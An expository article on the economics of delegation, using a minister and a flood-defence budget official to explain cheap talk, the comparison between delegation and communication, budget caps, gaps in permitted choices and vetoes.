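# Delegating Decisions to Informed but Biased Agents, or Keeping Them

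## The choice between handing over a decision and keeping it

Delegating a decision means giving the right to make it to someone else, usually someone who knows more about the matter. Legislatures delegate to agencies, ministers to officials, company owners to managers, and people increasingly to AI systems. The person or system that knows more often wants something slightly different, so economists and political scientists study when delegating benefits the one who delegates. The economist Bengt Holmström developed the classical model of this problem in 1977.

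Suppose a minister must set next year's budget for a flood-defence programme, somewhere between nothing and £100 million. The right figure depends on the condition of the river banks, the price of labour and the number of houses near the water. The official who runs the programme knows these things and the minister does not. But the official also cares more about flood defence than the minister does, or enjoys running a large programme, and so would spend somewhat more than she would if she had the same facts.

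The minister is the *principal*, the person or body that holds the right to decide and may delegate it. The official is the *agent*, the better-informed party who may advise the principal or be given the decision (an AI system in this role is an *AI agent*). The *state* is the fact that determines which decision is best, in this case the budget the minister would choose if she knew everything the official knows. The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the decision the agent wants and the one the principal would want if both knew the state. If the informed minister would choose £60 million and the official wants £70 million, the bias is £10 million. Bias does not imply dishonesty, since an official may want the higher figure in good faith. *Discretion* is the range of budgets from which the official may choose, and *commitment* is the minister's ability to keep to an arrangement after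 she learns something that makes breaking it attractive.

### Three options and two losses

The minister can decide using only what she already knows. She can ask the official for advice and then decide, which is *communication*. Or she can let the official decide, with no power to reverse the choice, which is *delegation* in the strict sense.

British government offers everyday examples of the last two. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for ministers by the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes the "submission", a document in which civil servants explain why a decision is necessary, set out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommend one for the minister to sign off. Ministers cannot read a submission on everything. Under the Carltona principle, which the courts have accepted since a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory, officials may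 exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. FTB Chambers (2020), a set of barristers, explains that the minister remains responsible for what the officials do, so this is not delegation in the strict sense. The distinction also blurs when a minister signs every recommendation as it arrives, because the minister then keeps the right to decide only on paper.

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, describe a choice between moving knowledge to the person who has the right to decide and moving that right to the person who has the knowledge. Some knowledge is hard to move. After a bad decision, it is often obvious which detail about a machine or a legal rule would have prevented it, and that detail alone would have been easy to pass on. But nobody knew beforehand which detail would matter, so the expert would have had to convey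 a whole body of knowledge, most of which would never be used. Moving the decision instead creates a control problem, because the person who now decides has interests of his own.

Most of the formal models leave out the effort of communicating and concentrate on motive. The state is a single number that the official could report in a second, but the minister has reason to doubt the number she hears. Advice in these models is *cheap talk*, which means that the official can give it without effort or penalty, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. An official with an upward bias would exaggerate if the minister believed him, so she discounts what he tells her and makes the decision without some of his knowledge.

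Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe the resulting trade-off as one between losing information and losing control. A minister who keeps the decision loses information because she acts on less than the official knows. If she delegates it, the decision draws on everything he knows, but she loses control to someone whose aims differ somewhat from hers. Ball and Gao (2023) trace the dilemma to discretion, which the agent needs in order to use his information but which also lets him steer the decision toward his own aims.

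Commitment matters because the minister will be tempted to take the decision back. Suppose she hands over the budget, the official sets it at £70 million, and she knows that he always wants £10 million more than she does. She can work out that the right figure is £60 million, and she would like to cut the budget to that. But an official who expects the cut will ask for more, and his choice will no longer be a reliable guide to the facts. So she gets the full use of his knowledge only if she can leave the budget at a level she knows is too high, which is hard in many organisations. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) quotes earlier work on firms, which describes delegated decision rights as "loaned, not owned" because an owner can always overrule a manager later.

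### The standard model

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) sets out in full the three assumptions needed to calculate the two losses. Its example is an investor and a financial adviser who earns commission, but the mathematics is the same for the minister.

The budget is expressed as a fraction of £100 million, so every possible figure lies between 0 and 1. The official knows the state, x, while the minister knows only that x is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally likely.

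The second concerns what she wants. If she ends up with a budget a when the right one was x, her loss is (a − x)², the difference between the two multiplied by itself. An error of 0.1 (£10 million) gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The minister would therefore rather be wrong by £10 million for certain, a loss of 0.01, than toss a coin between being exactly right and being wrong by £20 million, which gives an average loss of 0.02. She tries to minimise her *expected loss*, which is the average loss over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by how likely each case is.

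The third assumption is that the official has the same kind of loss but measures it from x + b. Whatever the facts are, he wants the budget to be b above the minister's ideal.

Now take the uninformed decision. The minister does best to choose the middle of the range, 0.5. If she is lucky and x is 0.5 she loses nothing, if x is 0.3 she loses 0.04, and in the worst cases, where x is 0 or 1, she loses 0.25. The average over the whole range is

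∫₀¹ (½ − x)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

Any other fixed budget a would add (a − ½)² to this figure.

Under full delegation the official sets the budget at x + b, even where that takes it above 1. The budget misses the minister's ideal by b in every state, so her expected loss is b². With a bias of 0.1 she loses 0.01, about an eighth of her expected loss from deciding uninformed. Delegation is better than deciding uninformed whenever b² is less than 1/12, or b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.289. In the flood-defence case, if the minister's only alternative is to guess, she should prefer to hand over the budget to any official who would overspend by less than about £28.9 million, which is a large bias relative to the average ideal budget of £50 million.

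Under squared loss, the expected loss of any arrangement is the variance of the error (how much it scatters around its average) plus the square of the average error. If the minister guesses, her errors vary widely but average zero, so her expected loss is their variance. If she delegates, the error is always b, so her loss is b². Losing information and losing control can therefore be measured in the same units. If she keeps the decision but takes advice, she corrects for the bias she knows about, so her errors again average zero, but the advice is vague and some variance remains. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegation also beats communication, so long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

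The cut-off of 0.289 depends on the assumptions. If the minister already knows that the right budget lies between £40 million and £60 million, her expected loss from guessing is only 0.0033 and the cut-off falls to about 0.058. She should then keep the decision from an official with a bias of 0.1, though she would have delegated to him when she knew nothing. The choice depends on the size of the bias relative to her own ignorance, and also on the official's ignorance. Ottaviani considers an agent whose information is correct with probability t and otherwise worthless, and who cannot tell which. Full delegation then has an expected loss of (1 − t²)/12 + b², and the cut-off falls to t times 0.289. If the official's information is correct half the time, the minister should delegate only if his bias is below about 0.144.

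The cut-off depends on the assumption of squared loss. If the minister cared instead about the plain distance between the budget and the right figure, her average loss would be 0.25 from guessing and b from delegating, so the cut-off would be 0.25 rather than 0.289. The ranking changes only for officials whose bias falls in the narrow range between those two figures. This agrees with a wider finding by Bendor and Meirowitz (2004). In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, they complained that the literature had rarely moved beyond a core of standard assumptions, but found that surprisingly few of its results depend on risk aversion, which squared loss introduces.

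*Random Cap* (2026) still starts from the core assumptions of squared loss, a constant bias and no payments. Recent papers have mainly relaxed the assumptions about what the principal knows. In *Delegation without Priors* (2026), she has no idea how likely each state is, and in one extension she knows only an upper limit on the bias. Her best rule in that extension is the one she would choose for an agent whose bias equals the limit.

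### Why money seldom solves the problem

In the standard model, the minister can pay the official to tell the truth. Ottaviani shows that she can learn the state exactly if she promises him a payment of 2b(1 − r), where b is his bias and r is the figure he reports. The payment shrinks as the report rises, just fast enough to remove the gain from exaggerating. With a bias of 0.1, an official who overstates the figure by 0.1 gets the budget he wants, which is worth 0.01 to him, but loses 0.02 in pay.

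The average payment is b, measured on the same scale as loss. For any bias below 1, this is more than b², so paying for the truth costs the minister more than letting the official decide.

| Bias b | Loss from full delegation | Loss from deciding uninformed | Average cost of paying for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.083 | 0.2 |
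| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 0.3 |

The comparison depends on a rule that the minister can pay the official but he cannot pay her. If she could charge him, she could threaten to guess without hearing his advice, and he would pay her to listen. Civil servants do not pay to give advice, so this possibility is of little practical use.

Real pay schemes are very different from either arrangement. No government department cuts an official's salary for each extra million he recommends. It could reward results instead, but Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, gives several reasons why such rewards tend to be weak in the public sector. Many results are hard to measure reliably, and his example is the US State Department's success in promoting the country's long-range security. Even when results can be measured, somebody has to weigh one goal against another, as when the Environmental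 Protection Agency must cut pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Often an agency has no counterpart to be compared with, as with a national tax authority, which has no domestic rival. Strong rewards for the measurable part of a job also damage the rest of it. For example, tax collectors who are paid according to how much they collect may well harass taxpayers.

In May 2026 the UK Government announced in *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister rewards “the doers not the talkers”* that senior civil servants' pay rises would depend on performance for the first time. Under the UK Government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026), officials in the lowest senior band, who earn between £86,000 and £117,800, receive at most £3,000 extra for the top rating, compared with £1,000 for a satisfactory one. These rises take up 1% of the senior pay bill,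 and separate one-off performance awards may take up at most 3.3%. The money depends on a manager's appraisal of the whole year, so it is only loosely tied to any single decision, such as whether a flood-defence budget was £10 million too high. The OECD has described the results of performance-related pay reforms in its member countries' civil services as mixed.

When the principal cannot tie payments to what the agent does, her main remaining instrument is the set of decisions she lets the agent choose from. A budget ceiling is a familiar way to limit that set. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) formulate the problem this way in *Optimal delegation*.

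### Models, experiments and records

A model's conclusions follow with certainty from its assumptions. With a uniform state and squared loss, for example, the minister's cut-off for delegating is an official's bias of 0.289. But the model is not evidence that ministers reason this way or that officials' biases stay constant from one state to the next.

In a laboratory, researchers set the state, the bias and the payoffs, so they can test whether people make the decision the model predicts. There are reasons to expect that people will not always do so. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that some advisers may dislike lying, some managers may take advice at face value, and workers may punish a manager who restricts them. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which people gave up expected earnings to keep control, as if they valued the right to decide in itself, a motive that squared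 loss does not account for.

Statutes and field studies cover cases where the assumptions hold only roughly. A real minister can usually overrule her officials, though this does her some political harm, so her commitment is partial. Her officials know only some of the relevant facts and may have to work to learn the rest. She may not know her own ideal budget, since, as Tirole observes, a political process defines an agency's goals, which shift over time. Researchers can count the limits a legislature writes into a law, or follow what officials do after a reform widens their discretion. They rarely know what the right decision would have been, so a budget that looks too high may reflect the official's bias or a fact about the river banks that only he knew.

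## Models of advice: why delegation can beat communication

If the minister keeps the budget decision and asks for advice, her loss depends on how much the official tells her and how much of it she can believe. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled this for one adviser whose bias the listener knows. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) treats their model as the usual reference.

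In the model, the official first learns the state. He then sends the minister a message, which can take any form and has no direct effect on his payoff. She has made no promise about how she will respond, so she revises her view of the state and sets the budget that now looks best to her. Crawford and Sobel looked for *equilibria*. An equilibrium is a way of reporting for him and a way of responding for her that neither would want to change as long as the other kept to theirs.

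### Why she cannot believe an exact figure

If the minister subtracts £10 million from every figure that an official with a bias of 0.1 gives her, he starts adding £20 million. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, describe how his advice becomes noisy because he anticipates her correction.

Ottaviani gives a short proof that no cleverer correction would help. Suppose the minister had a code that let her recover the exact state from the official's message. When the right budget was £50 million, he could send the message for a state of £60 million, and she would set exactly the budget he wanted. He would do this in nearly every state, so the code would stop working.

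Vaguer messages can still be credible, because the official wants only a somewhat larger budget than the minister does. If he can only say "low" or "high", exaggerating means saying "high" instead of "low", which may push the budget well above the figure he wants.

### The case of a £10 million bias

Suppose the official says "low" when the state is below some cut-off and "high" when it is above. The minister then knows only which range the state lies in, so she picks the middle of that range.

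An official whose state falls exactly on the cut-off must be indifferent between these two budgets. If he preferred the higher one, so would an official just below the cut-off, who would then say "high" as well. His ideal budget lies b above the cut-off. The lower budget lies half the lower range below the cut-off, and the higher budget lies half the upper range above it. He is equally far from both when

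half the lower range + b = half the upper range − b,

so the upper range must be longer than the lower one by 4b.

With b = 0.1, the two ranges differ in length by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they are 0.3 and 0.7 long and the cut-off is 0.3. The minister sets £15 million when she hears "low" and £65 million when she hears "high". If the right budget is £20 million, the official would like £30 million. That is £15 million away from the low budget and £35 million away from the high one, so he truthfully says "low". If the right budget is £35 million, he would like £45 million, which is closer to the high budget, so he says "high".

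Within a range of length w, the minister's average squared error is w²/12. Her expected loss is therefore 0.3 × 0.09/12 + 0.7 × 0.49/12, or about 0.031. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the upper range, because the official says "high" in 70% of cases, and the minister then learns only that the budget should be between £30 million and £100 million.

A third message does not fit. The same indifference condition applies at every cut-off, so each range must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, the next two would need 0.4 and 0.8, which is more than the whole scale. In general, N messages can survive only if

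2N(N − 1)b < 1,

and the minister's loss with N messages is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N ranges were equally long, and the second is the extra loss because they are not. (Ottaviani's draft prints the first term as 1/(12N). That must be a slip, since it gives 0.052 for the case above, where adding up the two ranges gives 0.031.)

Even a very small bias makes advice coarse. An official who wants only £1 million more than the minister can use seven messages. The lowest covers a range about £2 million wide, and each range after it is £4 million wider than the one before, so the highest is about £26 million wide.

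The words themselves do not matter. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, remarks that the sender could use the names of football teams. He also points out that, however closely the two sides' interests align, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores him. Crawford and Sobel concentrated on the equilibrium with the most messages, which both sides prefer before the official learns the state. In the budget example, they agree because the minister's errors average zero in every equilibrium. The official's expected loss is therefore always hers plus b², and anything that makes her better informed helps him by the same amount.

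### Dessein's comparison

The table compares the minister's loss of b² under delegation with the best she can do with advice.

| Bias b | Messages that survive | Loss from communication | Loss from delegation | Better for the minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Delegating |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | Delegating |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | Delegating |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | Delegating |
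| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | Delegating |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | Keeping the decision |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the official has only one message to send, which carries no information, so the minister has to guess. Delegating is still better than guessing until the bias reaches 0.289. Between those two figures, she should let him decide even though his aims are too far from hers for him to tell her anything.

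Ottaviani proves that, in this example, delegation is better than communication whenever advice carries any information. With exactly two messages, the formula for the loss from communication reduces to b² + 1/48, so the minister loses about 0.021 more than the b² she would lose by delegating, whatever the size of the bias. With three or more messages, the second term of the formula is at least 8b²/3, which alone exceeds b².

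Dessein proved that delegation beats communication when the conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty. Ottaviani reports that the result holds for a wide class of symmetric loss functions, not just squared loss, and for distributions of the state other than the uniform, provided the bias is small enough.

The general result holds because the loss from delegation shrinks faster than the loss from communication as the bias falls. For small biases, the loss from communication is about b/3 and the loss from delegation is b², so halving the bias roughly halves the first and cuts the second to a quarter. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof explain that the distortion in what the agent says is an order of magnitude larger than the distortion in what he would do. If he decides, he shifts the budget by only b, because going further would hurt him. When he advises, each range has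 to be 4b longer than the last, and these increments add up.

The minister's uncertainty matters because the choice between advice and delegation depends only on the ratio of the official's bias to that uncertainty. If she already knows that the right budget lies between £40 million and £60 million, a bias of £2 million has the same effect as a bias of £10 million on the full scale. In either case, the official can credibly send only two distinct messages, and she loses three times as much by asking for advice as by delegating. In the 2000 working paper, Dessein added that the gain from delegating also varies with the principal's risk aversion.

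The official also prefers delegation, since he loses nothing under it in any state. If he instead sent one of two messages, with a bias of 0.1, he would lose 0.041 on average. So both would agree to delegate before anyone knows the state. But she will want to cut his budget afterwards, so the agreement depends on her committing not to.

The principal could instead keep the decision and promise to approve whatever the official recommends. Ottaviani shows that if she followed every recommendation, the result would be the same as delegating. But the official would not believe her promise, because she could still cut the figure he recommended. Formally transferring the right to decide is valuable because it removes this option. For the same reason, Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off, though she may gain by delegating to an intermediary.

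The theorem compares only two simple arrangements. *Learning from Experts* lists several other ways to get more out of an expert, including consulting a second one and dealing with the same one repeatedly. The theorem also depends on the standard model's assumptions that the agent knows the whole state and that the principal knows the agent's bias but has no information of her own. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof observe that decisions at the top are common in real organisations, which suggests that the theoretical case for delegating is not decisive.

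### A bias of unknown direction

The minister can correct the official's advice only if she knows which way he leans. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) adds uncertainty about the expert's bias to the model and finds that the decision-maker may then prefer to keep control and ask for advice.

In Ottaviani's version, the official is equally likely to want b more than the minister or b less, and only he knows which. Suppose b is £10 million, he names £50 million, and she believes that is the budget he wants. The right figure is then £40 million if he wants too much, or £60 million if he wants too little. Since both are equally likely, her best choice is £50 million, the figure he named. She makes no correction, so he has no reason to inflate or deflate his figure.

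Near the ends of the scale she does better than that. Her highest budget in this equilibrium is £90 million. An official who leans upwards reports £90 million whenever the right budget is £80 million or more, and £90 million is then correct on average. If he decided himself and the right figure were £95 million, he would set £105 million. Overall, she loses b² − 4b³/3 by asking for advice. For a bias of 0.1, that is 0.0087, compared with 0.010 from delegating. Advice keeps a slight advantage however small the bias becomes.

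Oddly, she would be worse off if she learned the direction of his bias. Her loss from communication would rise to 0.031, and she would have to delegate to bring her loss back down to 0.010.

This result applies only when the minister does not know the direction of the official's bias. A minister who has just taken office and does not know whether a budget official is a spender or a saver can reasonably take the official's recommendation as it stands. The result does not apply to the head of a flood-defence programme, who almost certainly wants more flood defence. Ottaviani cites earlier work in which the official is either unbiased or biased upwards. Because the minister discounts what both kinds say, even an unbiased official is not fully believed. Ottaviani conjectures that delegation still beats communication for small biases when the bias is known to be upward but its size is uncertain.

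An official who will advise a minister has a reason to hide which way he leans if she cannot guess it. Once she knows, she will discount his advice and he will lose influence with her.

### An official who knows part of the state

A less informed official does not necessarily make communication better than delegation. In Ottaviani's model of an official who is right only with probability t, each range has to be longer than the last by 4b/t, compared with 4b when he is always right. An official who is right half the time and has a bias of 0.1 can still send two messages, but he says "low" only when his information points to the bottom tenth of the scale. Delegation still does better whenever advice is informative, but the margin for this official is only about 0.005, compared with 0.021 for one who is always right, because he has less knowledge that could be lost in communication.

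An official may know some of the relevant factors perfectly and others not at all. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, found that this kind of ignorance can make the official's advice worse or better, and can even lead him to reveal everything he knows. The outcome depends on a quantity they call the "effective bias".

Suppose, for example, that losses are squared and the official knows the condition of the river banks, but nobody yet knows whether a new housing estate will go ahead beside the river. There is an even chance that it will. If it does, he will want £10 million more than the minister, and if it does not, £10 million less. When he reports on the river banks today, these differences average out to zero, so he wants the same budget as she does. He tells her the truth, and her budget is as good as the one he would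 have set. If instead the two would agree without the estate, and he would want £20 million more with it, he would exaggerate today exactly as an official with a bias of £10 million does.

Agastya and colleagues conclude that there is no general answer to whether the principal should delegate or keep authority, even when the two sides' preferences are arbitrarily close. They show this for squared loss, among other cases. In these cases, the amount of risk in the missing factor does not affect the quality of the advice.

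So a minister cannot conclude that she should let her official decide just because they mostly agree. She also needs to know what he has yet to find out, and whether it would bring their wishes together or drive them apart. If she hears about the housing estate before she has to sign, she can combine that news with his honest report on the river banks, but an official who had already fixed the budget could not take the news into account. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, also show that if the official can choose which facts to look into, his choice may depend on whether he will decide or advise.

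### Yes-or-no decisions and ministers who know something

Many official decisions have only two possible outcomes. A bank grants or refuses a loan, and an editor accepts or rejects a paper. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study such decisions and reach a different result from Dessein's.

Suppose the minister must approve or refuse a single flood barrier, which is as likely to be good as bad. She gains 1 from a good barrier and loses 1.5 from a bad one, so she would approve if she thought the chance of a good one was at least 60%. The official has studied the site and has a more exact figure for that chance, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. He gains 1.5 from a good barrier and loses 1.5 from a bad one, so he would approve at 50%. They disagree only when the chance is between 50% and 60%.

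If he recommends approval, she can infer only that the chance is between 50% and 100%. The average is 75%, which is high enough for her to approve. If he recommends refusal, the average is 25%, and she refuses. She always follows his recommendation, so the outcome is the same as if she had delegated. In the budget example, he would have inflated his figure because he expected her to trim it. Here she can only approve or refuse, so he has no reason to exaggerate. Her expected gain is 0.1875. It would be 0.2 if she could see everything he knows, and zero if she had to decide without him, because she would then refuse.

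She should keep following his recommendations even if his bias is large. In this example, she stops only when a good barrier is worth more than six times as much to him as to her, because he then recommends even barriers with less than a 20% chance of being good, and his approval is too weak a sign of quality. Beyond that point, she is better off keeping the decision than delegating. Garfagnini and colleagues say that delegation is always a bad idea when communication breaks down. The budget example contradicts this, since an official with a bias between 0.25 and 0.289 can tell the minister nothing, yet she still gains by letting him decide.

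The case for communication is stronger when the minister has evidence of her own. Suppose the chance of a good barrier is 40% based on her engineers' report alone. If the official's evidence is independent of hers, it would have to imply a chance of about 69% on its own to bring the combined chance up to the 60% she needs to approve. She cannot tell from a bare recommendation to approve whether his evidence is that strong. If he can say "perhaps" as well as "yes" and "no", she can approve on a "yes" and refuse on a "perhaps", while another minister with a more favourable report could approve on both.

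Delegating would waste some of the minister's own evidence. Garfagnini and colleagues suppose that she looks at her evidence first and delegates only if it is inconclusive. The official can infer from being handed the decision that her evidence was inconclusive, but not which way it pointed. The researchers prove that this arrangement does exactly as well as asking him for a plain yes or no, and worse than an exchange with three or more messages. Requiring both to agree is worse still, because an official who knows that the minister must also consent can be less careful about what he approves.

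For single approvals, a minister with no evidence of her own loses nothing by asking the official for a recommendation and following it, unless he is extremely keen on approval. A minister who has evidence should keep the decision and ask him how confident he is. She could do even better if she could promise in advance to disregard part of what she knows, because he would then apply a higher standard before recommending approval. But that promise would be hard to keep once she had the engineers' report.

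### Officials who dislike lying

Cheap talk has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. But many people dislike stating a figure they know to be false, so a minister can learn much more from them. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite Kartik's (2009) theoretical result that costs of lying can improve communication and may make it more attractive relative to delegation.

Suppose that misstating the right budget by some amount is half as painful to the official as missing his preferred budget by the same amount, with squared loss in both cases. With a bias of £10 million, he then overstates every figure by £20 million, the point at which the gain he expects from a slightly higher budget equals the added discomfort of a slightly larger lie. The minister knows this, so she subtracts £20 million and arrives at the right budget. The official gains nothing by overstating, but he continues because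 she would subtract £20 million from an honest figure too. Her loss is zero, compared with 0.010 if she delegates.

The result weakens if requests are capped at £100 million, because the inflated figures then bunch at the cap and she can no longer tell the largest needs apart. It also depends on her knowing how much he dislikes lying. Experiments can test how truthful advisers are in practice.

Credulous listeners have a similar effect. In Ottaviani's version, the official advises many ministers, some of whom set whatever budget he names, and he cannot tell which. Overstating is now risky, since a credulous minister may give him more than he wants. If half of them are credulous, he again overstates by £20 million. The sceptical ministers subtract it and lose nothing, while the credulous ones overspend by £20 million and lose 0.04. The average loss is 0.02, twice what it would be if every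 minister delegated. Training more ministers to be sceptical raises the average loss, because he then overstates by more and the remaining credulous ministers overspend further. Ottaviani suspects that this effect may disappear when budgets have to stay within a fixed range.

When officials dislike lying, the minister and the official also disagree about who should decide. In the standard model, both prefer delegation. Here the minister prefers to keep the decision because she can correct for the official's exaggeration, while he prefers to make it himself so that he doesn't have to lie. An unusually scrupulous official stands to lose most if she keeps it. If she cuts £20 million from every request because officials normally add that much, and he asks for the right amount, his programme will get £20 million too little.

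## Models of limited delegation: caps, vetoes and intermediaries

A minister who lets an official set the flood-defence budget can still limit his choice. In Holmström's model, she names a set of permitted budgets before the official learns the state of the world, and he then picks the one he likes best. She in effect decides alone if the set contains a single figure, and delegates fully if it contains every figure. Arrangements such as "anything up to £70 million" or "either £25 million or £75 million" fall between these extremes.

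Naming a set of budgets for the official to choose from also covers the case where the minister asks for advice and promises to turn it into a budget by a published formula. The official would work out which budgets the formula could produce and give whatever advice led to the one he wanted, so she might as well list those budgets and let him choose. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek quote Holmström making the same point.

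### The best cap

An official with an upward bias never asks for too little, so only an upper limit can help the minister. A cap of c changes his choice only when he wants more than c, which happens when the right budget is above c − b. He then sets the budget at c. The right figure in these cases averages halfway between c − b and 1, and the minister wants the cap to equal that average:

c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b.

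The official gets exactly what he wants whenever the right budget is below 1 − 2b, and her loss there is b². Above that point lies a range of length 2b with the cap at its midpoint, so the average squared error is (2b)²/12. Her expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b × (2b)²/12 = b² − 4b³/3.

For a bias of £30 million, the best cap is £70 million. If the right budget is below £40 million, the official overspends by £30 million, and these cases contribute 0.036 to her expected loss. In all other cases he sets £70 million, which contributes another 0.018. The total is 0.054, compared with 0.090 if she delegates without a cap and 0.083 if she decides alone. So delegating with a cap can be her best option even when deciding alone is better than delegating without one.

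The cap stays useful until the bias reaches £50 million, whereas full delegation becomes worse than guessing at £28.9 million. When the bias is £50 million, the best cap is also £50 million. The official always wants at least that much, so he always chooses the figure she would have chosen without him. A cap matters much less when the bias is small. With a bias of £10 million, a £90 million cap reduces her loss only from 0.010 to 0.0087.

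Below the cap, the official still overspends by b. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the minister cannot gain by reducing this overspending, even with lotteries. To lower the budget when needs are small, she would have to stop the official from claiming larger needs. Without payments, she can deter him only by making the budgets that follow larger claims more uncertain. That uncertainty affects every higher state, and she loses more from it than she gains from the lower budgets.

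### When the permitted range should have gaps

Suppose the minister forbids every budget between £40 million and £60 million. An official who wanted £45 million now settles for £40 million, which helps the minister, but one who wanted £55 million moves up to £60 million. If the state is uniform, these moves cancel out, so the average error is still b, but the errors vary more. The minister's average loss across the affected states rises from b² to b² + w²/12, where w is the width of the gap. With a bias of £10 million and budgets measured in units of £100 million, her loss rises from 0.010 to 0.013.

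The moves no longer cancel if small needs are much more common than large ones, because the official then rounds down more often than up. Alonso and Matouschek's condition uses F(x), the probability that the right budget is below x, and f(x), its density at x. A single cap is best if F(x) + b·f(x), where b is the bias, rises across the whole scale, and the minister should decide alone if it falls throughout. The sum always rises if the right budget is uniformly distributed, and it rises for any smooth distribution with positive density if the bias is small enough.

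In one example, large needs become steadily rarer, with the density falling by a factor of about 2.7 for every extra £20 million. The right budget then averages about £19 million. If the official's bias is below £20 million, the minister should let him choose the budget up to a cap. If his bias is above £20 million, the minister should ignore him and set £19 million every time.

A gap in the permitted budgets can also help when an official reacts too weakly to the facts. Suppose he agrees with the minister when £50 million is right, but changes his preferred budget by only £2.5 million for every £10 million change in need. If he can choose freely, he picks budgets between £37.5 million and £62.5 million, and her expected loss is 0.047. If she permits only £25 million and £75 million, he picks the lower figure whenever the right budget is below £50 million, and her expected loss falls to 0.021.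 Melumad and Shibano (1991) found the conditions under which permitting exactly two decisions is best, assuming squared loss and a uniform state.

In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek show that a single range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. In 2013, Amador and Bagwell extended the conditions for a single range to many other kinds of payoff and applied them to tariff caps. In *Generalized Delegation*, Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) also cover separate permitted decisions and mixtures of ranges and separate decisions, which they call "escalators and stairs". On an escalator the agent gets exactly what he wants in each state, while at a stair his choice jumps from one permitted decision to the next, as when a hospital offers volunteers a few fixed shifts.

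A minister who has no idea how likely each state is might judge a rule by her expected loss in the worst state. A fixed cap then gains her nothing, because any fixed rule that responds to the official's information exposes her to his full bias in some state. *Delegation without Priors* finds a better rule that uses chance. The minister always permits one low default budget, never permits budgets in a gap just above it, and permits a higher range whose limits she draws at random. With a bias of £30 million, the default is about £28.5 million and the gap extends to at least £31.5 million. The gap stops an official with small needs from choosing a budget slightly above the default. The rule reduces her worst expected loss modestly, from 0.090 to 0.081.

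### One limit on many decisions

A minister who oversees several programmes can limit their total budget instead of capping each one. Suppose an official runs ten programmes with independent needs, and she fixes their combined budget at £500 million. He wants more for all of them but can only move money between them, so he sets each budget the same amount below his preferred figure. Each budget then misses the programme's need only by the difference between the average need and £50 million. Ignoring the rare cases in which a budget would fall below zero, her loss is 1/120 (about 0.0083) per programme, however large his bias. With separate caps, her loss per programme would be 0.0087 if his bias were £10 million and 0.054 if it were £30 million.

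*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2025) reports Frankel's earlier proof that the principal's loss from a limit of this kind disappears as the number of independent decisions grows. The decisions must be independent because, if a wet winter raises the needs of all ten programmes together, a fixed total leaves every one of them short. Vaidya (2025) finds that an organisation buying through an agency with too little concern for cost should cap the agency's expected spending and leave it free below that cap.

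### Vetoes and the closed rule

Many principals let the agent propose a decision but keep the right to veto it. After a veto, some default applies, such as last year's budget. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal, even though she would use it only when she preferred the default, because the agent takes the veto into account when he makes his proposal.

Suppose the default budget is £50 million and the official's bias is £10 million. If the right budget is £55 million, the official would like £65 million. If he openly proposed that, the minister would infer that £55 million was right and refuse, because £50 million is closer to it. She therefore rejects modest increases, and an official who needs a modest increase has to ask for a large one. In one equilibrium, he proposes £90 million whenever the right figure is between £60 million and £80 million. The minister knows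 that the right figure averages £70 million in these cases, and she accepts because £90 million is no further from that average than £50 million is.

The default stands when the right budget is between £40 million and £60 million, and the veto helps her in those cases. In the remaining cases the official gets his usual extra £10 million. Overall she loses b² + 16b³/3, or 0.015, compared with 0.010 under full delegation, because the jumps to £90 million add more to her loss than the veto removes. In another equilibrium, which is better for her, he can also propose £70 million. This lowers her loss to 0.011, still slightly more than under full delegation.

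The exception for extreme conflict follows from the same example. The minister accepts a proposal only when she expects it to be at least as good as her own best guess of £50 million. With a veto, she therefore never loses more than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone. Under full delegation, she loses more than 0.083 once the bias is above 0.289.

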